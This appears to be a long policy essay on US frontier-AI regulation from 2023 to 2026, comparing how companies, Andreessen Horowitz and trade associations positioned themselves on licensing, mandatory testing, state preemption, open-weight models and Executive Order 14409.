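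Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense to him. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, he answered, "No, I think some policy is good," and added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He compared AI with air travel, where passengers don't think about doing the safety testing themselves. But passengers trust planes partly because aircraft designs are certified, which is a form of prior approval.

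### The proposed ten-year ban on state laws

Days after the hearing, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their budget bill, with no federal rules to replace them. Cruz had asked Altman about a ten-year "learning period" for the states. Altman said that he wasn't sure what that meant, but that he liked the idea of a single light-touch federal approach.

The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. But Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that guidance and regulation could help the field advance.

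Anthropic opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws. In the *New York Times* on 5 June, Dario Amodei called it too blunt and warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He asked Congress to make frontier developers publish how they test for serious risks and what they do to reduce them. He wrote that such a federal standard, once in place, could supersede state laws.

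Anthropic set out the proposal in more detail in July. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of their test results, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the administration's finished plan, including its support for safety testing, and called transparency standards a crucial next step. Under Anthropic's proposal, Heron's developer would have to publish a summary of its hacking tests, but no outside body would have to run them or check the results.

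The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The dispute then returned to California, where Wiener was sponsoring SB 53. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a testing agreement with CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI had made a similar offer to the White House in March, proposing voluntary testing in return for relief from state rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September.

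### Which companies reversed their position

| Company | Federal testing in 2025 | State laws in 2025 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary, with rewards for taking part | Preempt rules on frontier-model security | Reversed on licences and compulsory tests |
| Microsoft | More investment in testing; standards that industry helps write | No pre-approval; reportedly lobbied for the ban | Reversed on licences |
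| Google | Voluntary evaluations | Preempt laws on frontier models; reportedly lobbied for the ban | No reversal |
| Meta | Put its emphasis on freedom to release open models | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | No reversal |
| Anthropic | Build federal capacity; compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risk | Opposed the ban | Softened its demand for compulsory tests |

OpenAI's change can fairly be called a reversal. Altman's own statements could in principle be consistent, because in 2023 he proposed licences as developers approached artificial general intelligence, while in 2025 he was answering a hostile question about heavy-handed approval. But in its March 2025 filing, OpenAI told the White House that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence, and still asked for testing to be purely voluntary.

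Smith's change of position on pre-approval drew less attention but was about as large. The licences he had supported in 2023 were a pre-approval requirement. He consistently supported standards.

Google and Meta had never endorsed licences. Google still preferred rules for particular uses, and it now also asked for preemption. Meta defended open models throughout.

In 2023, Amodei asked for new models to be required to pass safety tests before release, but Anthropic later retreated from that position. By March 2025 it wanted mandatory testing only if the evidence justified it, and that summer it mainly asked for publication. It still argued for a binding federal duty and opposed the ban on state laws, so accounts of the whole industry turning against regulation are wrong about Anthropic.

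### Explanations for the change

OpenAI warned that the American lead over China in AI was "not wide and is narrowing", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, five months after Kwon's letter against SB 1047, so R1 can't explain that opposition. Platformer similarly wrote that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to support policies they already wanted. Anthropic also cited R1, but as a reason for more testing, because it had found that the model answered most questions about biological weapons even when the person asking clearly meant harm.

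The strength of the China argument also depends on the rule. If the government held every American model for 60 days before release, the public would get each model 60 days late, but developers could train the next one in the meantime, so the delays would not add up. Requiring a permit before training could shrink a narrow lead much more. A test run while the developer prepares the release might cause no delay.

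A wish to please the new administration can explain why companies stopped asking for licences in 2025, and the timing fits well. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Axios in March that the company's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". Anthropic still wanted testing, but it too changed its vocabulary. Platformer, whose writer disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, noted that the company's filing used the word "safety" only in connection with the AI Safety Institute and presented the risks as matters of national security. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". This explanation does not account for why OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought SB 1047 while Joe Biden was president.

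OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states by early March. Most did not concern catastrophic risk, and legislatures pass only a small share of the bills introduced. Still, companies had good reason to expect conflicting rules, which helps explain why they wanted preemption but not why they opposed a federal mandate. Congress could have passed a single testing law that preempted state laws on the same risks, and a company worried only about conflicting state rules should have welcomed it.

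The companies' requests closely matched their commercial interests. Meta, which released open models, wanted freedom to release them. Google, which sells models to other businesses, didn't want to be liable for its customers' misuse. OpenAI wanted protection from state liability rules, and by May it had more than 500 million weekly users who might have to wait for new products under a licensing scheme. But critics had also used commercial interest to explain why OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023. It therefore explains little about why the companies changed position, unless something else had changed what was profitable. The new administration may have done that by making it likely that companies could avoid federal rules altogether.

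Lehane said companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying AI, and that the greatest danger might be missing the opportunity. Altman described a change of mind about government rather than the models, telling Schatz that he had learned more about "how the world works" and feared excessive policy.

The companies' technical evidence weakened the case against binding rules. In February 2025, a few weeks before Lehane's interview, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belonged, was telling the White House that many questions about how to test these abilities remained open. OpenAI may have become more confident in its safeguards, but it had not found that its models were less dangerous than it had thought in 2023.

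The new administration best explains the timing, and commercial interest best explains what each company requested. Neither explanation shows whether the companies were right about binding rules. OpenAI changed its position again in 2026 and by September was calling for mandatory national rules, while the same president was in office and competition with China continued.

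## Andreessen Horowitz's federal roadmap and the open-source objection

Like OpenAI and Google in 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed binding federal rules on frontier models, but it claimed to do so on behalf of much smaller companies. Its founders had introduced the name "Little Tech" for those companies in July 2024 in *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policies the greatest threat to them (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). In December 2025, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, by Jai Ramaswamy, Collin McCune and Matt Perault, set out the law the firm wanted from Congress. State officials were then resisting federal preemption. Nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against curtailing state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside.

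### What the roadmap would change

Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of models largely alone. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares AI to a hammer, because the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Under the roadmap, fraud and civil-rights laws still apply when a person commits fraud with AI or an employer's AI tool discriminates. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps in existing law, and Congress would give them the money and technical staff to bring cases.

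Several of the roadmap's nine parts have little to do with testing. They cover protections for children, help for displaced workers, energy, research and the government's own use of AI. The firm also suggests creating a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which could offer small companies and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools.

The firm would accept one disclosure requirement for models, which it compares to a nutrition label. The developer of a base model would publish:

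- who built it;
- when it came out and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the languages it supports;
- its licence or terms of service.

Less powerful models would be exempt, and no developer would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights. A buyer could learn from the label that Heron, the imaginary model from the hacking test, handles text in forty languages, but not that it took the protected file in six of twenty runs. The firm argues that disclosure should help consumers choose, and that further paperwork favours companies with large legal departments. That is a fair standard for a consumer label, but such a label would give the government no information about catastrophic risk.

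The roadmap would have Congress regulate model development while states police harmful uses within their borders. States could still enforce their laws on consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety, and injured people could still sue. a16z argues that a large state that regulates how developers build models in effect sets the rules for the whole country. California's SB 53, which makes developers publish safety frameworks, would count as regulation of model development, which the roadmap leaves to Congress. The roadmap contains no equivalent federal duty, so Congress could adopt all nine parts and leave developers with fewer obligations on catastrophic risk than California already imposes.

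Punishing harmful use works for fraud and discrimination, where a court can identify the wrongdoer and compensate the victim, but it works badly for a biological attack, which is already a serious crime and which nobody can undo. Perault partly conceded this in a16z's 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, where he called existing law a good place to start but "probably not where we end". He was more doubtful about acting before any harm occurs, which he compared to moving against a person because he is predicted to commit a crime. The comparison is weak, because testing a model deprives nobody of liberty. Regulators routinely examine aircraft and medicines that have not yet hurt anyone, and Fortune (2026) observed that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

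McCune offered nuclear power as a counterexample. He said the United States had built only two or three new plants in the 50 years since it set up its licensing system, although nobody had intended that result. High construction costs and slow growth in demand also held the industry back, but the example shows that an industry can build very little under a licensing agency.

### What the firm accepts on testing and what it calls licensing

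The roadmap suggests, as one option, that a technical federal office identify, test and benchmark dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or nuclear attacks and the ability to evade human control. No developer would have to submit a model. The office could examine any product on sale and download open-weight models, but it would see unreleased models only if their developers agreed. The firm wants policy to rest on "evidence, not headlines", but the most useful evidence would come from unreleased models.

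The roadmap also claims that AI adds no net new cyber risk, because it helps both attackers and defenders. That does not follow, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while a hospital with a small IT department may need months to patch all of its machines.

By 2026 the firm was somewhat more open to testing. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune described making CAISI permanent by statute as relatively uncontroversial. Perault could imagine CAISI offering a range of affordable benchmarks for startups and large companies to test against. Customers would compare the results, and the government could use them when it bought AI systems. But he said of requiring developers to reach a certain score before release, "We hear that as licensing."

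He is right about that case, since a government that sets the passing score decides what a company may release. But his definition does not cover a compulsory evaluation without a veto, such as the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A developer that must hand over its model but may release it whatever the result does not need approval to release it. The firm would have to oppose that arrangement because of cost or delay.

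McCune's main fear about benchmarks was regulatory capture. He described a case in which the ten largest laboratories write a test, a regulator approves it, and a startup then finds that only those ten can pass. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of capture. Offering several benchmarks reduces the risk, but it also lets a developer publish only the one on which its model looks safest. Anthropic foresaw that developers might choose outside evaluators in the same way, and suggested that agencies rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random.

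Perault also objected to protecting companies from lawsuits in return for voluntary certification, because startups that could not afford the certificate would still face lawsuits from which their larger rivals were protected. OpenAI had proposed a similar arrangement to the White House in March 2025, in which companies that chose to undergo testing would receive liability protection.

### The firm's investments

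Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, whose position on certification it opposed. It has also invested in xAI, another frontier developer, and in smaller companies that publish model weights, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs. In 2025 it led a $2 billion first funding round for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Marc Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008. The firm therefore stands to profit from the success of large AI companies as well as "Little Tech."

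Andreessen Horowitz, which also pays for election campaigns over AI rules, argues that its funds run for 10 to 20 years and would lose money if unsafe products ruined the market. McCune acknowledged that telling lawmakers the firm's interests match the country's sounds like "pitching my book". Long investments give the firm a reason to care about defects that drive customers away, but a weaker reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe, because most of the victims would be neither customers nor investors.

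### Compliance costs for a startup with $50 million in revenue

a16z argues that complying with a legal duty costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. McCune contrasted five people in a garage with a thousand-person compliance team, and Perault said many companies in the firm's portfolio have no general counsel. a16z says audits, impact assessments and compelled disclosures "cost money and capacity". It argues that if small companies must meet the same duties as large ones, fewer of them will survive and customers will have less choice. a16z (2026) repeated the point to the federal antitrust agencies that April, warning that complex or conflicting legal standards can stifle competition.

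If testing, reports, lawyers and an outside evaluator cost every developer $5 million a year, they would take 10 percent of the revenue of a startup earning $50 million, but only 0.025 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion. Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies, but how much that matters depends on which companies the law covers.

Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations in training and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The table applies these thresholds to three imaginary companies, all of which exceed the computing threshold.

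| Developer | AI revenue | Research spending | Covered? | A $5 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $50 million | $80 million | No | Does not apply |
| The startup after it has grown | $510 million | $400 million | Yes, by revenue | 1 percent of revenue |
| Open-weight laboratory | $100 million | $1.5 billion | Yes, by spending | 0.3 percent of research spending |

The startup is exempt even though its model is above the computing threshold, because it does not meet the financial criteria. To meet them, it would need ten times its revenue or more than twelve times its research budget. If a modern chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A company with $50 million in revenue could afford that much computing.

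For companies that the thresholds cover, $5 million is a small expense. Congress could write a more expensive law, but compliance would have to cost $50 million a year to take a tenth of the revenue of the smallest company covered by the revenue criterion. The open-weight laboratory can also easily pay for an evaluator, but it would have difficulty with the evaluator's conclusions about a model that anyone may modify.

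### Whether thresholds fall and obligations spread

The firm does not consider exemptions sufficient. Perault said people often reassure him that a rule will apply to only three or five companies. He said this misses his point, because he wants many more companies competing at the frontier. A startup that is exempt today may hope to train a frontier model in three years. The firm also argues that thresholds end up covering more companies than their sponsors intended.

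A fixed computing threshold is likely to gradually take in companies that are no longer near the frontier. In a 2024 a16z interview about California's SB 1047, Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, predicted that the bill's limit of 10^26 operations "would quickly expand to cover many more models". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports part of this prediction. Computing has become cheaper, so more developers can reach any given threshold. But the amount of computing used to train notable models has grown faster than prices have fallen, so training them has become more expensive.

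The interviewer also made a poor comparison, saying that by the bill's parameters, Apple's Macintosh G4 of the 1990s would have counted as a threat to national security. SB 1047's threshold was 10^26 total operations used to train a model, which a computer performing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach. The bill also required a training cost above $100 million, so cheaper chips alone would not have made it apply to inexpensive models.

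As a remedy, a16z has itself argued for thresholds based on revenue. In a conversation with Perault that a16z published, investing partner Guido Appenzeller discussed why thresholds based on computing power or training cost can catch startups. Anthropic's revenue criterion meets much of a16z's request, but its spending criterion does not, because it would cover a company that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. Such a company can still pay for compliance, though, and its model may be as dangerous as OpenAI's.

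Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal suggested a revenue limit of about $100 million, as PPC Land reported. Its 2026 framework raised this to $500 million, adjusted for inflation, and kept the spending limit at about $1 billion. But the framework's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Under the framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework also raises the possibility of a later threshold based on capabilities, in case developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Such a threshold could cover the small companies that the current criteria exempt.

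Congress could write the financial minimum into the statute, so that an agency could not lower it without a vote of Congress. That would answer the firm's worry that obligations would spread, but a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would still be exempt. Removing thresholds altogether would be worse for startups. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that a system without computing thresholds would punish them, because regulators would have no simple way to exclude most models from scrutiny.

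### Approval delays and the shortage of assessors

Waiting for approval could cost much more than filling in the forms. An established company can keep selling its current model while a regulator examines the next one, but a new company may have nothing else to sell while it pays its staff with investors' money. The imaginary open-weight laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on research, so it would spend about $250 million during a 60-day review, the longest that the Gottheimer–Lawler bill allows. It would not lose all of that, because its researchers could work on the next model. But losing even a tenth would cost it five times the assumed yearly cost of compliance.

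Delay can also hurt incumbents, because a leading company that has to wait loses some of its lead. It favours them when the regulator deals faster with companies it knows, or when a newcomer runs out of money first. The argument about delay does not apply to published self-tests, or to audits done while the product is on sale.

Outside assessments can cause delays if few people are qualified to carry them out. The opinion newsletter amuse on X made this argument in September 2026 against parts of the FRONTIER Act, though it acknowledged that the bill reserves its licensed assessors for the very largest developers. It described an imaginary city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, a shortage that would stop construction as effectively as a ban. If the law requires an assessment to do business, a large company can keep a scarce assessor on retainer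 while a laboratory of twelve engineers waits.

Supporters of mandatory testing accept that assessors are scarce. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that no mature system of independent evaluators exists, yet it would have developers engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Khan (2026), in a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan depends on have not been built. Sexton (2026) supported mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, but considered CAISI's budget, which he put at $15 million, too small for systematic assessments.

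The severity of the shortage depends heavily on how many developers the law covers. If each developer released four models a year and one team needed six weeks to assess each model, five developers would require 120 weeks of work a year, which three teams could do. Fifty developers would require 1,200 weeks, or about 25 teams. A narrow law could therefore start with a small number of assessors, while a broad one would produce the queue that the newsletter describes.

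Even if the queue for assessment is short, newcomers could still be last in it. The newsletter proposed that Congress require assessors to publish their waiting times and explain rejections in writing, and that it consider letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Anthropic suggested pooled funding for evaluators and, eventually, a government body that could carry out evaluations itself. These measures are compatible, and it would be better for Congress to put them in place before the testing duty begins.

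### Whether an open-weight developer can certify safety

The open-source objection would remain even if there were plenty of assessors. It rests on the assumptions that a developer must show its model will be safe in use, and that this safety depends on safeguards and monitoring. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies. An open-weight developer therefore cannot honestly certify that its model will be safe, so a law requiring this certification effectively bans open release.

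Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), he has argued that developers can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse once they publish a model's weights. The last chance to find a danger in an open-weight model therefore comes before publication, which makes the case for testing stronger for open models than for closed ones.

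The objection also wrongly assumes that a developer must certify how people will use its model. An open-weight developer cannot promise that, but it can measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. It can also retrain the model for harmful tasks, as an attacker might, and test it again. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that they still fell short of its "High" risk level. A developer with results like these has good grounds for publishing the model.

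The result of Heron's evaluation would depend on how its developer released it. Suppose it never reaches the protected file with safeguards on, but succeeds in six of twenty runs with them off. An evaluator could reasonably accept the closed version and object to publishing the weights. This reflects what each release gives an attacker, though open-weight developers would see it as discrimination. Anthropic's framework would produce much the same result, because it lets an agency act when an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe even after taking active safeguards into account, and users can remove nearly all of a published model's safeguards. The framework's rules for developers make no separate provision for open weights, and its requirement that companies protect model weights from theft makes little sense for a company that gives them away.

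The safety side still faces two difficulties. First, a test before publication cannot show what people will achieve with the model two years later, using better tools and training methods, and a strict regulator could cite that uncertainty to refuse every open release. Second, blocking an American model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download from China, where developers need not submit to American tests. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used* calls for new laws to be based on marginal risk, the danger a technology adds to what exists already. That standard is sensible for open models, but applying it requires testing both the new model and its available rivals, and a developer that may refuse the test can keep its model's marginal risk unknown.

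### The 2026 open-weights letter

The dispute became more public in July 2026, during a debate about whether the United States should ban Chinese models. In a letter on 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked policymakers to promote open-weight AI, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. According to Forkast, it initially had about 25 signatories, including Meta, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

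OpenAI soon signed the letter, as Fortune (2026) noted. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Google, Amazon, IBM, SpaceX, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Mistral, but not Anthropic. Several signatories are among the largest companies in the world, so the letter does not represent only small developers.

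The signatories first made an economic case. Companies and universities can build on an open model without paying frontier prices for every task, and competition among model makers and cloud providers should lower costs. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic's customers had just experienced the risk of such dependence in June, when the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the government's order. They lost both models at once, but would have kept any open model they had downloaded.

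The signatories' security argument is less convincing. They acknowledged that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can be breached or fail unseen, and that wide access lets more people find and fix faults. Defenders do need capable models, though a developer can give vetted defenders access to a closed one. The signatories also pointed to open-source software, which many programmers can read and correct, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in the same way.

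The signatories asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and wanted narrow legal remedies for its unlawful use. Anthropic's framework treats some distillation as an attack that companies should monitor and report.

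The letter endorses rigorous evaluation and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and it does not oppose a duty to test. That position is consistent with a law requiring Meta to test a model and publish the results before releasing its weights, but probably not with one letting an agency stop the release because of a predicted danger, since the harm would not yet have occurred. OpenAI signed the letter weeks after asking Congress for mandatory testing without a government veto. Microsoft has moved further from its earlier position, since its 2023 blueprint would have confined the most capable models to licensed data centres.

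## Trade associations and the voluntary federal testing institute

In 2024, several trade associations asked Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing centre later renamed CAISI, and to establish it in law. One of them, TechNet, had opposed California's SB 1047 that summer. The two positions were compatible because the associations wanted a federal body that could help their members without giving them orders. The institute could test a model only if the developer agreed, and it could not stop a release.

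### The letters of 2024

The campaign began on 23 April 2024, when BSA, whose members sell business software, joined four nonprofits in asking Congress to meet a $48 million NIST request for work that included AI research, standards and testing. The nonprofits were Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety, Public Knowledge and the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group. More than 80 organisations signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, as well as the ACLU, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development.

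In July, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents hardware and software companies, organised a letter asking Congress to authorise the institute. More than 45 organisations joined them, as Gastfriend (2024) reported in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. The signatories argued that many businesses were holding back from AI because they could not judge its risks, and that companies outside the technology industry could not design their own tests. The institute would work with industry to write voluntary guidelines for these companies. The signatories saw NIST's lack of regulatory authority as an advantage.

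On 21 October, ITI and ARI (2024) wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, asking Congress to combine two bills that committees had already approved, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and pass the result before the end of the year. The combined bill would establish the institute in law and fund its research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". Google and Anthropic, which had not signed in July, joined OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in signing the letter, as did TechNet and BSA. Congress passed neither bill.

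Several signatories wanted much more than a voluntary institute. The Center for AI Policy had published its bill for compulsory permits six months earlier, and Encode and the CAIS Action Fund had just co-sponsored SB 1047. They could still sign because the phrase "pre-deployment testing" does not specify whether a developer may refuse, and because a future regulator would need trained examiners. TechNet could accept these examiners because they would have no power over its members. The coalition therefore showed broad support for federal expertise, but it is poor evidence that the signatories agreed on what the government should do after a bad test result.

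The ACLU and Public Citizen signed the April letter but not the later two. This may be because NIST's wider budget also supported work on bias, or they may not have been asked to sign the later letters. Four business groups that did not sign the October letter may not have been asked either: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress. The last three represent mainly internet and technology companies.

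### What companies gain from voluntary testing

A permanent institute would give a developer one federal office to deal with, staffed by people who understood its models, and access to expertise it cannot easily hire. A company may know that its model answers questions about pathogens well, but not which answers would remove a real obstacle for an attacker, because some of that knowledge is classified. When Microsoft agreed to federal testing in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's technical and national-security expertise complemented the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

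Federal standards could also help the associations' campaign against differing state laws. NetChoice (2025) told the White House that a "50-state patchwork" imposed impossible burdens and asked for a light-touch national framework. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. NetChoice applauded it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to make a national policy permanent (*U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations*, 2025). BSA was more cautious, welcoming the plan to draft legislation but saying the best way to proceed was a law "grounded in areas of consensus".

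Voluntary testing helps the associations politically because they can tell Congress that a federal system already exists and that states need not build their own. It does not displace any state law by itself. In 2025, OpenAI offered to take part in voluntary testing in return for relief from state rules.

The developer also makes the final decision on release, even after a bad test result. The main drawbacks for the developer are the staff time required and the risk that someone leaks or steals confidential information.

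Most of these gains do not require testing to be voluntary. Congress could require every frontier developer to submit its models to the same experts, protect the companies' secrets and still leave each release decision with the developer. It could also preempt state laws on the same risks. Developers would lose the freedom to refuse and some control over timing. An association that opposes even this kind of mandate therefore has to argue that those freedoms are valuable in themselves, or that Congress would later turn the test into a licensing requirement. The second argument is more plausible, since several groups that signed the 2024 letters wanted such a requirement.

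### Executive Order 14409

Trump made voluntary testing presidential policy on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, had alarmed officials that April. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft would have made vetting compulsory. A later draft made vetting voluntary but asked for 90 days of access to each model. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

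Industry representatives and David Sacks lobbied against the executive order's earlier language, and the final version cut the period to "up to" 30 days. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks calls the change "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a release.

The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the programme. They were to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then:

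- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help the government choose "trusted partners" that would receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. Several news reports got this wrong. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026), for example, placed the 30 days before full public release. If the developer of the imaginary model Heron wanted banks and power companies to have it on 1 April and the public to have it on 1 May, it could open Heron to the government on 2 March. Officials would then have time to find dangerous flaws before any outside users got access.

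The programme covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) also noted that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The order requires nothing of a developer whose model does badly. Commerce, which runs CAISI, has only a consulting role, so a developer could now face two voluntary programmes run by different departments, rather than the single counterpart at NIST that ITI and BSA had requested.

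Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials cannot cite the programme as authority for a licence. It does not bind Congress, where one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had staff and safety rules, The Standard reported in November. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one such power, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

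### How the associations responded

CCIA (2026) praised the voluntary framework and its protections for confidential information and intellectual property. The text supports both points, since it subjects government access to requirements on secrecy, cybersecurity and insider risk. BSA (2026) also approved of the voluntary approach and wanted cyber defenders to get first access to powerful models. It asked the US government to work with friendly governments on similar partnerships, because its members sell software abroad and want to avoid a different test in every country.

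BSA also welcomed what it called a "structured and transparent process", but the benchmark is classified and nothing in the order requires officials to publish the framework. The White House announced in August that the framework was ready but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. BSA may have meant openness between the government and participating companies, but smaller software companies and the public could not check the rules.

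NetChoice was the most suspicious. It expected Trump to keep the arrangement light but feared that later presidents would use the order's vague powers to pressure companies, as it accused earlier administrations of doing over social media. Unless Congress acted, it wrote, the framework might "not remain voluntary". An executive order is weak protection because the next president can replace it without a vote.

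Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made a similar point about durability in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NetChoice wanted a statute to limit the government, but the two representatives wanted one that also imposed duties on developers, through binding safety plans, incident reports and independent audits.

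TechNet applauded a "collaborative, innovation-driven approach" but did not mention testing. ITI, the U.S. Chamber and Chamber of Progress do not appear to have issued statements on the order.

| Association | October 2024 letter | June 2026 order | What it asked of Congress or federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Organised it with ARI | No apparent statement | A statute and money for the institute |
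| BSA | Signed | Welcomed voluntary, phased testing | The same, plus a national AI law built on consensus |
| TechNet | Signed | Applauded cooperation | A statute and money for the institute |
| CCIA | Did not sign | Welcomed voluntary testing and secrecy rules | Regulation that leaves companies flexibility |
| NetChoice | Did not sign | Feared it would become compulsory | A light national framework in place of state rules |
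| U.S. Chamber | Did not sign | No apparent statement | A permanent national framework in place of state rules |
| Chamber of Progress | Did not sign | No apparent statement | No apparent request on federal testing |

None of the seven appears to have asked for mandatory testing of frontier models. ITI, BSA and TechNet did the most to support a public testing body, while NetChoice and the Chamber put more effort into stopping state rules. A group can want both, as BSA did, but their priorities would matter if Congress offered to preempt state rules without funding testing.

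Opposition to licensing also extended beyond business. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that had signed the April 2024 letter, welcomed the order's attempt to avoid a licensing regime. Its vice president of policy, Samir Jain, warned against using the order to punish companies for political reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Applauds Trump AI Order, Calls for Strong Cybersecurity Execution*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had a similar fear about the NSA director's discretion, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. He has reason to worry, because the order contains no criteria for designating a model or choosing a trusted partner. Sacks said officials had agreed to cover only models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, but the order doesn't include that limit either.

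### Frontier developers and business users

The associations represent companies that build frontier models and many more that buy them. The National Retail Federation, Lockheed Martin and Schneider Electric signed the October 2024 letter. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, welcomed the 2026 order mainly as protection for finance, communications, power and other essential systems.

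A bank that buys access to Heron has different interests from Heron's developer. The bank cannot run its own classified tests, so a federal evaluation gives it useful information about a supplier. If the law imposed the testing requirement on about five frontier developers, the usual complaint about the burden of testing would apply mostly to them, and the bank would bear little of the direct cost. The bank might still pay slightly more for the model or get it later, and it could reasonably fear that Congress would extend the requirement to companies that merely use AI.

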